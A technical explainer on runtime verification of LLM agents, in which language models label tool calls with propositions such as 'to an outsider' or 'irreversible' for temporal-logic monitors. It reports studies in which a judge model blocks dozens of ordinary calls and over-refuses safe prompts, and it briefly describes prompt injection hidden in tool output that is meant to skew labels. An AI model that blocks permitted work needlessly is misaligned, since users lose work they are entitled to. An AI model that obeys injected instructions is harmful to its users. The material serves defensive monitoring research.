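# Language models as labelers of semantic propositions over agent tool calls

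## How a tool call becomes a true-or-false statement in a temporal rule

Runtime verification checks a single run of a program against a rule stated in logic, either while the program runs or afterwards from a recording. Several research groups have recently applied it to software agents built on large language models, which learn from large amounts of text to produce text. In such an agent, the model chooses the next action and ordinary software carries it out, for example by opening a file, sending an email or booking a flight.

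Many of the rules people want these agents to follow are about the order of events. For example, an agent must get approval before it issues a refund, and must not message an outsider after it has read a confidential file. Logicians have had an exact notation for such rules since the 1970s, and a small program can check them. But the notation works on statements that are true or false at each moment, and an agent's tool calls contain file names, addresses and free text. A person or program first has to decide which calls count as messages to outsiders, and in some recent systems another language model does this.

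### Tool calls and traces

A tool call is a structured request from an agent to an outside program. It contains a tool name, such as `send_mail`, and arguments, such as the recipient and the text, and it returns a result. In *AgentLTL*, Elkoussy and Perez (2026) represent each call as a record of its name, arguments, result and position. The trace is the ordered list of these records from one session.

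Researchers divide the trace into steps in different ways. *Specification-based Security Evaluation of Real-World Agents Tool-Calling under Long-Horizon Context Tasks* (Fu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) counts the request and its result as two events, so one call takes two steps. *Symbolic Temporal Supervision of LLM Agents Using Contracts* (Xiao, Liu and Nuzzo, 2026) gives each agent action a single step and adds the result to it when the tool returns. The example below follows the second convention, which is simpler. Under this convention, a test on an email's recipient can run before the email is sent, but a test on a result has to wait for the tool to finish.

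### From a trace to sets of true propositions

An atomic proposition is a statement that is true or false at a given step of a trace and is indivisible in a temporal rule. For a trace of *n* calls, the labeling function *L* maps each step *i* to *L(i)*, the set of propositions that are true at that step. A label is the truth value that *L* assigns to one proposition at one step. Labeling turns the trace into a sequence of sets, *L(1)*, *L(2)*, …, *L(n)*, and the text of the calls is not used after that.

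In an example from Fu and colleagues, an agent reads a file named README.md, and the tool returns text containing the word "hello". One proposition states that the agent is calling the read tool, and another states that the returned text contains "hello". The first is true only when the agent makes the request, and the second only when the tool returns the text. Their software determines these truth values itself and passes only them to nuXmv, the program that does the temporal reasoning, so nuXmv never receives file names or contents.

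The running example is an office assistant with four tools. It can read files, send mail, delete folders and put a yes-or-no question to its user. Its rules need four propositions:

- `read_conf`: the call reads a file on a fixed list of confidential files.
- `confirmed`: the call asks the user for confirmation, and the result is "yes".
- `to_outsider`: the call sends a message to someone outside the company.
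- `irreversible`: the call does something that nobody can undo.

A few lines of code can determine `read_conf` by looking up the path in the list, and `confirmed` by checking the tool name and result in the call log. The other two are semantic propositions, whose truth depends on meaning or circumstances that no fixed test on the call's fields can determine. For example, a freelancer who writes from a private address may or may not be an outsider, and a deleted folder may or may not be backed up. The assistant's operator uses a labeler for these two, which consists of a language model, its prompt, the context it receives, its settings and the code that reads its answer. A session of five calls has twenty labels, ten from lookups and ten from the labeler.

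*MENTOR* (Anand, Chatzi and colleagues, 2026) divides the work in much the same way. Its system checks an agent's calls against a company manual, such as one on business travel. A model, also called a labeler, turns the task description and free-text tool outputs into formal events, and a deterministic program does the rest.

### Three operators

The notation for the rules is linear temporal logic on finite traces. Amir Pnueli's original logic of 1977 describes sequences that go on forever; Giuseppe De Giacomo and Moshe Vardi gave the version for sequences that end in 2013. An agent's session ends, so the finite version fits. Three temporal operators are enough here. Let φ stand for any formula:

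- G φ ("always") holds at step *i* if φ holds at step *i* and at every later step.
- F φ ("eventually") holds at step *i* if φ holds at step *i* or at some later step.
- O φ ("once") holds at step *i* if φ holds at step *i* or held at some earlier step.

A proposition holds at step *i* if it belongs to *L(i)*. The sign ¬ means "not", and A → B is false only when A is true and B is false. A trace satisfies a rule if the rule holds at the first step. All three operators include the present step, which matters when one call makes two propositions true at the same step.

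The basic form of the logic has temporal operators only for the future. O belongs to a version that also has past operators. *Measuring Rule-based LTLf Process Specifications* (2023) uses past operators for business processes, and Fu and colleagues include them in their language for agents.

### Two rules for the office assistant

**Rule A** is G(`read_conf` → G ¬`to_outsider`). Whenever a call reads a confidential file, no call from that step on may send a message to an outsider. The rule allows messages sent to outsiders before the file was read. Anand and colleagues give a travel rule of the same form, in which no flight booking may follow a distance check that returns less than 500 km.

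**Rule B** is G(`irreversible` → O `confirmed`). Whenever the assistant does something irreversible, the user must have confirmed at that step or earlier.

Rule B is deliberately crude. It doesn't link a confirmation to a particular deletion, so one "yes" early in the session covers every later deletion. Rule A is coarse too, since reading the salary list once rules out even a harmless email to a caterer. Anand and colleagues avoid this problem by tying each proposition to a route. Otherwise, one short distance between two cities would forbid flights on every route.

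The same gap appears in published work on approvals. In *Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents*, Kekatos, Lekidis and colleagues (2026) check a rule shaped like Rule B on recorded agent sessions. One session contains a database search, a read, a request to confirm a deletion, and the deletion. Their software drops the first two calls, turns the others into an approval and a destructive action, and raises no alarm because the approval comes first. It also drops the arguments at this level, so the result no longer shows whether the user approved deleting that particular record. They describe fixing this by binding the approval to the specific object within a time window. In the office example, each folder would need its own pair of propositions and its own copy of Rule B. A single Rule B for all folders is easier to follow by hand and depends on labels in the same way.

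Rule B also assumes that confirmations appear in the trace. The recordings that Kekatos and colleagues took from AgentDojo, a benchmark in which attackers hide instructions in material that the agent reads, contain no approval events. O `confirmed` would be false at every step of such a trace, so Rule B would ban every irreversible action. Their own approval rules became bans in the same way, and together they flagged 36 of 123 harmless sessions simply because those sessions contained actions of a risky type.

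### Verdicts and monitors

The result of checking a rule on a labeled trace is a verdict. For a finished session there are two possibilities, satisfied and violated. During a session there has to be a third. Bauer, Leucker and Schallhart (2007), in *Runtime Verification for LTL and TLTL*, define the three by looking at every way in which the trace could continue:

- **violated**, if no continuation satisfies the rule;
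- **satisfied**, if every continuation satisfies it;
- **not yet decided**, in all other cases.

They argue that a check with only two values is misleading during a run, because it treats a rule that can no longer be broken the same as one that the next step could break. Their definition assumes infinite traces. *Monitoring Constraints and Metaconstraints with Temporal Logics on Finite Traces* (De Giacomo, De Masellis and colleagues, 2020) adapts the idea to traces that end at an unknown point, and splits the undecided case in two. An undecided rule is either temporarily satisfied, meaning it would pass if the session stopped now, or temporarily violated, meaning it would fail.

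Rules with F show why the split is useful. Elkoussy and Perez give the example G(search → F cite), which means that a citation must eventually follow every search. After a search without a citation, the rule is violated for the moment, but the violation becomes final only when the session ends, since the next call could always be the citation. Rules A and B, by contrast, are satisfied for the moment until a specific call breaks them, and if none has by the end of the session, the final verdict is satisfied. For rules of this kind, Xiao and colleagues prove that checking during the session finds the same violations as checking the finished recording.

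A program called the monitor produces the verdict. Bauer and colleagues build it as a deterministic finite-state machine, with a fixed number of states, in which the current state and the next set of true propositions determine the next state. The monitor for Rule A needs three states.

1. *Nothing read yet.* The monitor stays here until `read_conf` is true. It then moves to the second state, or directly to the third if `to_outsider` is true at the same step.
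2. *Confidential file read.* The monitor stays here until `to_outsider` is true, then moves to the third state.
3. *Violated.* The monitor never leaves this state.

In the first two states the verdict is "not yet decided". Rule B also needs three states, but only the starting state is undecided. If `confirmed` becomes true, the monitor moves to "satisfied" and stays there, because O `confirmed` will hold at every later step whatever the assistant does. If `irreversible` becomes true first, the monitor moves to "violated" and stays there. A single "yes" from the user therefore ends the monitoring of Rule B, which is another result of the rule's crudeness.

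Given the same sequence of sets, a monitor always passes through the same states and reaches the same verdict. Xiao and colleagues can make the stronger claim that the same *trace* always gives the same verdict, because they admit only propositions that a fixed test on the call and the session's record can decide. Once a model labels some of the propositions, that stronger claim is no longer guaranteed, because the model may label the same call differently on another occasion.

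### Five calls, and one label reversed

In the following session, the assistant reads the salary list, writes to a freelance bookkeeper at her private address, and then empties two folders. The labeler does not classify the bookkeeper, who works for the company three days a week, as an outsider, and it classifies only the deletions as irreversible.

| Step | Call and result | True propositions | Rule A | Rule B |
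|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | `read_file`, salary list; contents returned | `read_conf` | not yet decided | not yet decided |
| 2 | `send_mail`, to the bookkeeper; sent | none | not yet decided | not yet decided |
| 3 | `ask_user`, "Delete the folder Drafts?"; "yes" | `confirmed` | not yet decided | satisfied |
| 4 | `delete_folder`, Drafts; done | `irreversible` | not yet decided | satisfied |
| 5 | `delete_folder`, Old invoices; done | `irreversible` | not yet decided | satisfied |
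| End | | | satisfied | satisfied |

Step 1 puts the monitor for Rule A into its second state, where any message to an outsider would violate the rule. No later call is labeled as such a message, so the session ends with Rule A satisfied. The monitor for Rule B reaches its verdict at step 3, so the deletion at step 5 passes even though the user never agreed to lose the old invoices.

Now suppose the labeler had classified the bookkeeper as an outsider. The calls and the other nineteen labels are the same, but *L(2)* is now {`to_outsider`} instead of the empty set. The monitor for Rule A, already in its second state after step 1, moves to "violated" at step 2 and stays there. Rule B does not mention `to_outsider`, so its verdict does not change. Some label changes affect neither verdict, as would be the case if the labeler had instead classified the deletion at step 5 as reversible.

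The reversed label changes a line in an audit of a recorded session, but in a live session it could change what happens next. A system like Xiao and colleagues' checks a proposed call before the tool runs and by default blocks it if it would permanently violate a rule. With the reversed label, such a system would have blocked the mail to the bookkeeper and sent the assistant a message about the blocked call, and steps 3 to 5 might have looked quite different. For this reason, Xiao and colleagues' replays of recorded attacks follow the original session only up to the first block.

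Labeling mistakes have had measurable effects even when no model did the labeling. Kekatos and colleagues labeled calls by matching keywords, and found that "ack", which they used to detect approvals, also matched unrelated tool names in the benchmark's Slack tasks. The matching had also labeled some calls that only read data as approvals or payments. After they corrected the matching, without changing the temporal rules, the share of successful attacks on which a rule fired rose from 61.6% to 70.1%, and the share of harmless sessions flagged fell from 31.7% to 29.3%.

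## What makes a proposition semantic, and when it has a definite answer

Kekatos and colleagues could repair their keyword matching because its mistakes were obvious on inspection. The office assistant's operator will not always be able to recognize mistakes so easily. Whether a message to a contractor goes to an outsider may have no agreed answer, or the answer may depend on a fact that the labeler never receives.

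### When no fixed test is enough

A proposition is semantic when no fixed test on the call's fields gives the intended truth value in every case. Sometimes this is because the fields don't contain the answer, so the proposition can be true of one call and false of another with identical fields. In *Can You Undo It?*, Waghmare and Sufi (2026) typed text into a form in a browser tab, closed the tab and reopened it with the browser's own restore command. Text in a plain box came back in their Chromium and Firefox setups but not in Safari, and text in a rich editor came back in none of them. The agent's call to close the tab doesn't show whether the text can be restored this way.

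In other cases the fields do contain the answer, but finding it requires understanding what they say. *What Can Be Enforced?* (Ray, 2026) gives the example of an assistant that must never email personal information to anyone who is not on an approved list. A program can check the list, but someone has to read the email to know whether it contains personal information. Ray writes a semantic predicate as a function π that takes the session's history and the proposed action and returns 0 or 1. A fallible judge approximates π by computing a score and answering 1 when the score reaches a threshold. Its false-alarm rate is the probability that it answers 1 when π is 0, and its miss rate is the probability that it answers 0 when π is 1. Both rates assume that π has a value for every action, so the judge's errors cannot be measured where nobody has settled that value.

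Developers can still write a fixed test. *AUTOSPEC* (Ma, Zhou et al., 2026) builds safety rules from small programs, one of which checks for destructive commands such as `rm -rf` and `os.remove`. In one worked example, the rule misses unsafe deletions made with the Python function `shutil.rmtree` until the system adds a second test. The original test always gave a definite answer, but to a narrower question than whether the action was destructive.

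Tool descriptions usually don't help either. Many agents reach their tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard that lets developers mark a tool as read-only, as destructive or as reaching outside systems. *What a Random Draw from the MCP Registry Contains* (2026) found no such marks on 1,626 of 2,766 tools (58.8%). A mark also describes the whole tool, so it can't show whether a particular `send_mail` call goes to a colleague or a stranger.

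### Why people dispute a label

There are three reasons why a label may be contestable, and each has its own remedy:

- The concept is vague. People who know every relevant fact still disagree, so the operator needs a sharper definition.
- The labeler lacks a fact. It needs more context.
- The labeler misjudges. The definition and the facts in its input determine the answer, and it gives a different one. Here the operator needs a better labeler.

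To find out which applies, the operator can show the case to a few informed people and give them every fact they ask for. If they remain divided, the concept is vague. If they agree only after learning something the labeler didn't have, a fact was missing. If they agree using only the labeler's input, the labeler misjudged. A more capable model reliably fixes only misjudgments, although it may also guess a missing fact well.

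All three appeared when Waghmare and Sufi reviewed their own labels. They sort tools into five classes, from R0 (no effect) to R4 (irreversible), and Sufi rated a sample of 150 tools with suggestions from an AI system. Some of his ratings differed from the original labels because they rested on different assumptions about who may carry out the recovery and whether outside observers matter. He left two tools unrated because he had too little evidence of how they worked. The AI system recommended "no effect" for a browser search tool because it overlooked an option that names an output file.

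### Four possible outsiders

A contractor with a company email address isn't on the payroll, but has an account and perhaps a signed confidentiality agreement. A payroll manager and an IT manager could know all of this and still disagree about whether the contractor is "outside the company", so the concept is vague. *RePolicy* (2026) describes the reverse case, in which a user asks an agent to help "my colleague" and the agent sends database credentials to a contractor at an external address.

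*AgentPrivArena* (2026) instructs labelers to treat an email domain or job title as relevant context but "not a blank check", and to judge whether this recipient has a legitimate reason to receive this particular fact. This is a different proposition from `to_outsider`. It may be closer to what a company cares about, but it is probably vaguer.

Suppose an agent sends a message to a mailing list with one external member. The list's address looks internal, and its membership is stored on the mail server, so the labeler lacks a fact it needs. Once someone supplies the membership, the proposition is clearly true as worded, because the message goes to someone outside. A prompt in *Capable but Careless* (2026) tells an agent to work out exactly who will read its output, and mentions that external attendees can see a calendar event's description. That's sensible, but a model can't work this out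 for a mailing list without the list of members.

Suppose an employee left last Friday, and the labeler's input includes her farewell message. If the labeler still treats her as a colleague because an old staff chart lists her, it has misjudged. If the input didn't include the message, the same wrong label would be due to a missing fact. The operator can distinguish the two errors only by keeping a copy of the labeler's input.

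Suppose the assistant can also edit shared documents, and it adds salary figures to one that anyone with the link can open. It has exposed the figures without sending anyone a message. The concept is vague again, this time because of the word "sends" in the definition rather than "outside". *Proof-Carrying Agent Actions* (2026) records a destination's type, visibility and ownership separately, along with the organization and account involved, instead of using a single label for external actions. The document would be company-owned but publicly visible, and the operator has to decide which property matters. For a rule against leaks, visibility seems the better choice.

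### Four possibly irreversible actions

Suppose an agent deletes a folder, and the folder stays in a bin for 30 days. The user can restore it during that time, and after that nobody can. Section 1's wording, "something that nobody can undo", has no time limit, so it is too vague to settle whether this deletion counts. *From Interaction to Impact* (Zhang, Schoop and colleagues, 2024) describes a similar problem in classifying the effects of actions on phones. The classification began with three categories of reversibility and had five after workshops with 12 experts. One of the five covers actions that a user can undo only within a set time, and another covers actions that become harder to undo at later stages, such as an order before and after shipping.

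The recipient of an email can't unread it. Waghmare and Sufi place the intended delivery of content to outsiders in R4, even if someone can delete the stored message. So a labeler that answers "reversible" because the mail program has a recall button is wrong.

But under the same wording, the labeler was wrong at step 2 of the five-call session, where it didn't label the email to the bookkeeper as irreversible. With that label corrected, the session would violate Rule B at step 2, because the user had not yet confirmed anything. Rule B would require a confirmation before the first email of every session, even one to a colleague about lunch. Few operators would want that, so in this case they should change the definition before looking for a better model.

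Whether a refundable payment can be undone is vague, because "undo" can mean restoring the earlier state or making up for the change. *Revisable by Design* (2026) calls an action irreversible only if no compensation exists or its cost is prohibitive, so an ordinary refundable payment is reversible. Waghmare and Sufi put compensable actions in a separate class. *POLAR* (Kang, Cho and colleagues, 2026) uses a score from 0 to 1. An action that can be compensated at a loss scores *w*(1 − *l*), where *w* is a person's confidence in the tool's description and *l* is a weight for the loss, such as a cancellation fee. The system blocks calls that score below 0.80, so a chosen number sets the boundary between reversible and irreversible. With *w* = 1, a loss weight of 0.1 gives 0.9 and the call passes, while a weight of 0.3 gives 0.7 and the system blocks it.

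**An overwritten file with an unknown backup.** The labeler doesn't know whether a backup exists. Waghmare and Sufi let a saved copy lower an action's class only if the system confirms the copy before the call. Even with a good copy, a file may become harder to restore cleanly as time passes, because other people can edit it. In their tests, when a second person edited the file after the agent, restoring the whole copy erased that person's work in all eight trials. A merging procedure kept the later work when the two edits were in separate paragraphs, and took no action when they overlapped.

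### Two operational definitions

An operational definition replaces a general description with conditions that a labeler can check. The operator could rewrite the two propositions like this:

- `to_outsider`: if the call succeeds, it makes content readable by at least one person who is not on the company's access register that day. The register lists current employees and contractors with a signed confidentiality agreement. The labeler looks at each member of a mailing list, ignores the domain of an address, and counts a document with a public link as readable by outsiders.
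- `irreversible`: if the call succeeds, either it makes content readable by an outsider, or it changes data or money in a way that the user cannot fully reverse within seven days, alone, with existing access and at no cost.

The seven days and the requirement of no cost are choices, and another company might make different ones.

| Case | Why the label is contestable | Label under the new definition | What remains open |
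|---|---|---|---|
| Contractor, company address | vague concept | false if on the register | whether the register is up to date |
| List with an external member | missing fact | true | lists whose members the company cannot see |
| Former employee | misjudgment, if her departure is in the input | true | delays in removing her from the register |
| Document with a public link | vague concept | true | links that a person makes public later, outside the trace |
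| Deletion, 30-day bin | vague concept | false if the user can open the bin | folders that only an administrator may be able to restore |
| Sent email | misjudgment | true if an outsider can read it, otherwise false | every open case of `to_outsider` |
| Refundable payment | vague concept | false for a full refund that the user can claim alone | refunds at the seller's discretion |
| Overwritten file | missing fact | unknown until someone checks for a backup | edits that others make later |

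The new definitions link the two propositions. In section 1, classifying the bookkeeper as an outsider changed the verdict on Rule A but not on Rule B. Now it also makes the mail at step 2 count as irreversible, and since no confirmation has been given by then, that step violates both rules. A single mistake in the register is enough to cause this, so an operator who treats label errors as independent will misjudge the risk.

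The definitions also reduce much of `to_outsider` to a lookup. For ordinary mail, code can compare the recipients with the register, just as it can check the approved list in Ray's example. The labeler still has to recognize less obvious ways of making content readable to outsiders, such as a comment on a shared ticket. But the register may not match what people mean by "outsider." If nobody has registered the bookkeeper, she counts as an outsider even if her manager doesn't consider her one.

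How much a proposition should cover is a separate choice. *SpecGuard* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2026), which checks conversations for attempts to get around a model's safety training, warns against two extremes. If a proposition already amounts to the final judgment, the temporal rule only repeats it. If it records a surface cue, such as a particular phrase, it becomes unreliable when someone rewords the message. The paper's 15 propositions describe intermediate facts, such as whether the assistant gave procedural detail. Each has a specified speaker and boundary, and the system keeps the evidence for it.

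By that standard, some published risk labels cover too much for Rule B. *WebGuard* (Zheng, Liao and colleagues, 2025) labels website actions as SAFE, LOW or HIGH, where HIGH covers significant or irreversible consequences that may affect others or carry legal, financial or ethical risks. Sending an email and deleting an account are both HIGH, but the label alone doesn't show whether anyone can undo the action. *When Neither Side Confirms* (Yao, Yang and colleagues, 2026) calls a tool destructive if some call to it can irreversibly delete or overwrite data, send messages, move money or run arbitrary commands. This definition suits a survey of tools, but if it were used to label single calls, it would mark every email as destructive.

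### What the labeler sees and when it answers

Even with a fixed definition, the label depends on what information the labeler receives. Anand and colleagues' labeler reads the task description and tool outputs, but labeling `to_outsider` also requires the register and the members of each list.

In Zheng and colleagues' dataset, annotators who were unsure about an action could carry it out and revise their label after seeing the result, while the models had to predict the outcome from the page. Leading models of mid-2025 reached less than 60% accuracy. Some of their errors may therefore come from missing facts rather than poor judgment, and the accuracy figure doesn't separate the two.

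The correct label can also depend on when the labeler answers. Before execution, it can decide only whether the call would be irreversible if it succeeded, which is how Waghmare and Sufi define their classes. After execution, it can decide whether the call did anything irreversible. If a deletion fails because the assistant lacks permission, the correct label is true before the call and false after it. Li and colleagues include this distinction in their notation, where propositions about a user's message depend only on the conversation up to that message, while those about the reply are evaluated once the reply exists. An operator who blocks calls live and audits them later should use the same version of each proposition for both, or the two checks may disagree even if both label correctly.

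The operator also has to decide whether the labeler may answer "unknown". The labeling function *L* from section 1 doesn't allow this, since a proposition either belongs to *L(i)* or doesn't. A labeler that must answer yes or no will guess when a fact is missing, and the labeled trace will not show that it guessed. Some monitors accept "unknown" as a third value.

Others need a default, which is usually the cautious answer. Waghmare and Sufi treat an unrecognized call as R4, and MCP treats a tool without marks as destructive. Cautious defaults can cause unnecessary prompts, an effect Yao and colleagues estimated by pairing sampled tools with 41 applications and development kits. For tools that looked destructive but weren't, the share of pairs with a prompt would rise from 19.9% to 82.4% if every application and kit asked the user before running any tool not marked as safe.

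### The same answer and the intended answer

A labeler is stable if it gives the same answer each time, and valid if it gives the intended answer. A labeler that always answers "false" to `irreversible` is stable but misses every irreversible call. Fixed tests can fail in the same way. The rule that missed `shutil.rmtree` would have missed it on every run.

When a proposition has a definite answer, disagreement between runs sets a minimum error rate. If two runs give different yes-or-no labels for the same call, one of them is wrong, so two independent runs that disagree on a share *d* of calls have an average error rate of at least *d*/2. For example, 96% agreement means an error rate of at least 2%. Disagreement doesn't set a maximum, because both runs can make the same mistake. If the concept is vague, nobody can calculate an error rate until someone settles the definition.

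Agreement between two labelings has the same limitation. In *Canonical Procedural Actions* (2026), two separate annotation contexts produced identical labels at all 185 points tied to tool calls, and scored 0.971 on labels tied to the assistant's messages. These figures are evidence that the labeling is stable, but a misreading of the instructions shared by both contexts could produce the same figures.

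Yao and colleagues compared model labels with human ones. The labels disagreed about destructiveness on five tools, and each time the model label was "destructive" for an action that people judged reversible or harmless. Errors that always run in one direction don't average out over a long session, so in the office assistant they would make Rule B fire too often.

### How far people agree

Some studies report agreement as the raw share of matching labels. Others use kappa (κ), which corrects for agreement by chance: κ = (*p* − *c*)/(1 − *c*), where *p* is the observed share of matching labels and *c* is the share expected by chance. A κ of 1 means perfect agreement, and a κ of 0 means no more agreement than expected by chance.

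The closest measure of human agreement on `irreversible` comes from Zhang and colleagues. Sixteen trained annotators labeled recordings of phone actions, two to each recording, with a third person to resolve disagreements. In raw percentages, the first two annotators chose the same reversibility category only 55.5% of the time. They agreed more often on the action's impact on other people (77.9%) and on what remains after someone reverses it (90.5%). Agreement on reversibility was low partly because there were five categories. Two people who chose "instantly reversible" and "multiple steps required" disagreed, yet both would answer "no" to `irreversible`. Merging categories can't lower raw agreement, but the size of any increase can't be calculated from the published figure.

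Merging labels doesn't necessarily make people more reliable, though. For *Auditing Provenance Sensitivity in LLM Agent Action Selection* (2026), three outside annotators with PhD-level training each gave 2,400 labels to factors that might influence an agent's choice of tool or argument. They agreed on 67.1% with four possible labels (κ = 0.608). When the researchers merged the labels into "invalid" and "not invalid", agreement rose to 85.4%, but κ rose only to 0.626, because most of the added agreement would be expected by chance.

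Agreement can be higher when the question is about the agent's task. In *When Actions Go Off-Task* (2026), three annotators decided whether actions on a computer matched what the user wanted, and if not, which of three kinds of mismatch applied. They reached a κ of 0.84 on 2,264 actions, after another annotator removed uninformative steps such as clicks on empty areas.

In Yao and colleagues' study, two models labeled 366 tools for destructiveness and for the kind of confirmation the code required. They agreed on destructiveness for 89% of the tools (κ = 0.70) and on confirmation for 95% (κ = 0.93). Two people then labeled 60 of the tools and settled their answers by discussion. Their joint answers matched the model labels on confirmation for 58 of the 60 tools (κ = 0.96) and on destructiveness for 51 of the 56 tools they felt sure about (κ = 0.75). In both comparisons, agreement was lower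 on destructiveness, which depends on consequences, than on confirmation, which depends on reading code. None of these figures measures how often the two people agreed before their discussion.

Waghmare and Sufi's review is weaker evidence. Sufi's ratings matched the original labels for 75 of 148 tools and were higher for 67 of the other 73. But he is a coauthor, and most of his ratings were AI suggestions that he approved in batches, so he and Waghmare decline to call the result independent agreement.

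Published figures leave out some disagreement because researchers remove the cases that cause it. *AURA-Eval* (2026) had three people label each sample. It dropped four samples because the scenario was ambiguous and there was no clear user request, and another four because more than one label was defensible. That is reasonable for a benchmark, but an office assistant's monitor can't drop a call because its label is debatable.

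None of these studies measures agreement on the two office propositions. Zhang and colleagues asked about reversibility on phones, Yao and colleagues asked about tools rather than single calls, and none asked whether a message goes to an outsider. An operator would have to measure agreement by having two people separately label the same sample of calls, with "unknown" as an allowed answer. If they agree on 85% of the calls, a labeler that agrees with one of them on 90% may have learned that person's habits as well as the definition.

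## Systems that use a model to label a trace

Even with both definitions settled and an up-to-date register, the office assistant's operator will still need someone to read text to assign some labels. Several recent systems use a language model to do this reading. They differ in which text the model reads and what kind of answer it is allowed to give.

### A labeler instead of a judge

The simplest way to use a model to check a session is to give it the rules and the trace and ask whether the agent complied. Researchers call a model used this way a judge. It has to work out what happened, keep track of the order of the calls and apply the rules, all in one answer. For the five-call session in section 1, a judge would receive both rules and all five calls. The labeler instead answers ten small questions, such as whether the mail at step 2 went to an outsider, and the monitor applies the rules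 to the answers.

Anand and colleagues ran DynaGuard, a judge model specialized in checking an agent's calls against written rules, on the same tasks as their own system, MENTOR. In one flight-booking task, DynaGuard blocked 50 calls in a row, including simple lookups, because the agent had not asked the user for confirmation, though the manual requires confirmation only for certain tasks. In another task, where the user wanted business class without an urgent reason, it blocked the agent's first attempt in 12 runs and allowed it in 2. In a third, it kept the agent from finishing because it failed to detect that the agent had already archived a report.

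The first of these is a mistake about the rule, and the third is a mistake about a fact in the trace. A monitor cannot misapply a rule, but the rule may be a bad translation of the manual. In MENTOR, another model, Claude Opus 5, translates the manual into rules. A labeler can still make mistakes about facts, but they are easier to find because each one is a wrong label at a particular step. For the archived report, no model would be necessary, since code can read the call from the log.

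### The same model in both roles

MENTOR and DynaGuard use different models, and MENTOR also advises the agent on what to do next, so comparing them doesn't isolate the effect of separating labels from rules. *PL-Guard* (Chatterji, Wang and colleagues, 2026) comes closer because it uses the same model, Phi-3 14B, both as a judge and as a labeler. Its system also separates labels from rules, but it has no temporal rules because it checks one prompt and one response at a time.

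The system's policy consists of propositions, such as "the request is harmful" or "the response is a refusal", and rules that combine them. For each proposition, the model receives the prompt, the response and a description of the proposition. The software then reads the probabilities that the model assigns to "True" and "False" as its next word. If these are *q*(T) and *q*(F), the probability of the proposition is *q*(T)/(*q*(T) + *q*(F)). For example, if the model assigns 0.6 to "True", 0.2 to "False" and the remainder to other words, the result is 0.75.

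ProbLog, a programming language for logic with probabilities, applies the rules. If a rule requires both a harmful request (probability 0.9) and a harmful response (0.8), and the two are independent, the rule's probability is 0.72. The software first looks for a rule about harmful help with a probability above 0.5, and recommends refusing or rewriting if it finds one. Otherwise it looks for a rule about needless refusal. The original model then writes a final response with the recommendation in its input.

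Chatterji and colleagues tested this on XSTest, a benchmark with 250 safe and 200 unsafe prompts, and used a separate model to grade the final responses. With the judge, the system gave harmful help on 12 unsafe prompts (6.0%) and refused or unnecessarily limited its help on 13 safe ones (5.2%). With separate labels and rules, those numbers were 1 (0.5%) and 36 (14.4%). Separating the two jobs produced more errors in total but far fewer harmful responses. A different threshold might have shifted that balance, so the result is weak evidence that either arrangement interprets text more accurately.

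Dividing the policy into more propositions helped slightly. The system gave harmful help on four unsafe prompts with 4 propositions and on one with 16. Increasing the number to 24 brought no further improvement.

The monitors in section 1 need labels that are either true or false. An operator could apply a threshold to each probability, or combine the probabilities over the session. Suppose the assistant has read a confidential file and then sends five emails, each with a probability of 0.2 of going to an outsider. A threshold of 0.5 would flag none of them, but if the five are independent, the probability that at least one went to an outsider is 1 − 0.8⁵, or about 0.67. In a long enough session, this combined probability would be high for almost any agent. Chatterji and colleagues had a similar problem with many weak rules adding up, and they act on the single most probable rule instead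 of the combined probability. For the emails, the right probability depends on why the labeler is unsure. If all five go to the bookkeeper, the only uncertain fact is whether the bookkeeper is an outsider, so the probability should stay near 0.2.

### How MENTOR labels a task and its results

The labeler in MENTOR has two jobs. The first, done before the agent calls any tool, is to turn the user's request into one or more pseudo tool calls, which are records in the format of a tool call that are never executed. The specification lists their names and arguments, with a plain-language instruction for extracting each argument. In Anand and colleagues' travel example, a request for a business trip becomes `request_travel(Toronto, Chicago, class=business, urgent=false)`. Code then records that the agent has to book a trip on this route and rules out business class, which the manual allows only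 if the reason is urgent and economy is full.

The labeler's second job is to classify the free text that some tools return. For each of these tools, the specification declares a small set of labels, and the labeler picks one or none. For example, when the distance check reports 700 km, the labeler picks "≥ 500 km". The software stores the label with the tool's result, where propositions can use it like any other field. Code then computes the truth value of every proposition that uses the label, so one wrong label can make several propositions wrong.

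Restricting the answers to a fixed list prevents malformed labels, but a well-formed label can still be wrong. *CaMeLoT* (Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues, 2026) measured how often this happens in a step much like MENTOR's first job. Claude Haiku 4.5 read 97 user tasks from AgentDojo and stated what each task required, using only listed tool names and forms of requirement. Every statement was well-formed, and the required actions exactly matched the reference answer for 85 tasks (87.6%). In three of the other 12, the difference was reasonable because the user had asked for the action only under some condition.

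The option to pick no label could also keep a rule from taking effect. In MENTOR's expression language, a missing field has an empty value. If the labeler can't classify the distance, the proposition that the distance is small would presumably be false, and the ban on flights would never begin. "None" would then have the same effect as "no", whereas some systems in section 2 treat an unknown as the riskier case. Whoever writes the specification could avoid this by adding a rule that requires a label before any booking.

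A fixed list of labels limits what an attacker can achieve. Someone who controls the text that a tool returns might hide instructions in it, but those instructions can only make the labeler return a wrong label. CaMeL, the Google DeepMind design that Nikolaou and colleagues extend, uses the same idea. A model without access to tools reads untrusted text, and its answer can change only the value of a variable. A wrong value may still be enough to cause harm. For example, the label "≥ 500 km" on a short route would permit a flight that the manual forbids.

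#### Before and after the call

Anand and colleagues distinguish two types of proposition by when their truth value can be determined. An **action proposition** depends on the proposed call, the objects it concerns and the earlier history, so code can evaluate it before the tool runs. An **observation proposition** also depends on the result of the current call. In the office example, `read_conf` is an action proposition, while `confirmed` is an observation proposition because it depends on the user's "yes". Of Section 2's two readings of `irreversible`, the one before the call is an action proposition and the one after the call is an observation proposition.

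Only an action proposition can stop the call it describes. But the result of each call becomes part of the history for the next, so a label assigned after a distance check can still stop a later flight booking.

This design doesn't fit `to_outsider` well. MENTOR's labeler classifies the user's request and the tools' results, while code evaluates the arguments of the agent's calls. Whether a message goes to an outsider depends on its recipients and sometimes its text, which are both arguments. The operator could have the assistant look up a recipient in the staff directory before each email and let the labeler classify the result. Alternatively, the labeler could also classify proposed calls, but the agent would then have to wait for a label before sending anything.

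### What changes when the labeler changes

To see how much the labeler matters, Anand and colleagues replaced its model and left the rest of MENTOR unchanged. They report Pass^3, the probability that three independent runs of the same task all succeed, averaged over the tasks. If a task succeeds in *a* of *n* runs, its estimate is C(*a*, 3)/C(*n*, 3), where C(*m*, 3) is the number of ways to choose three runs from *m*. An agent that succeeds in only some runs of a task therefore scores lower on Pass^3 than on the ordinary success rate. For example, four successes in five runs give 4/10, or 0.4, instead of 0.8.

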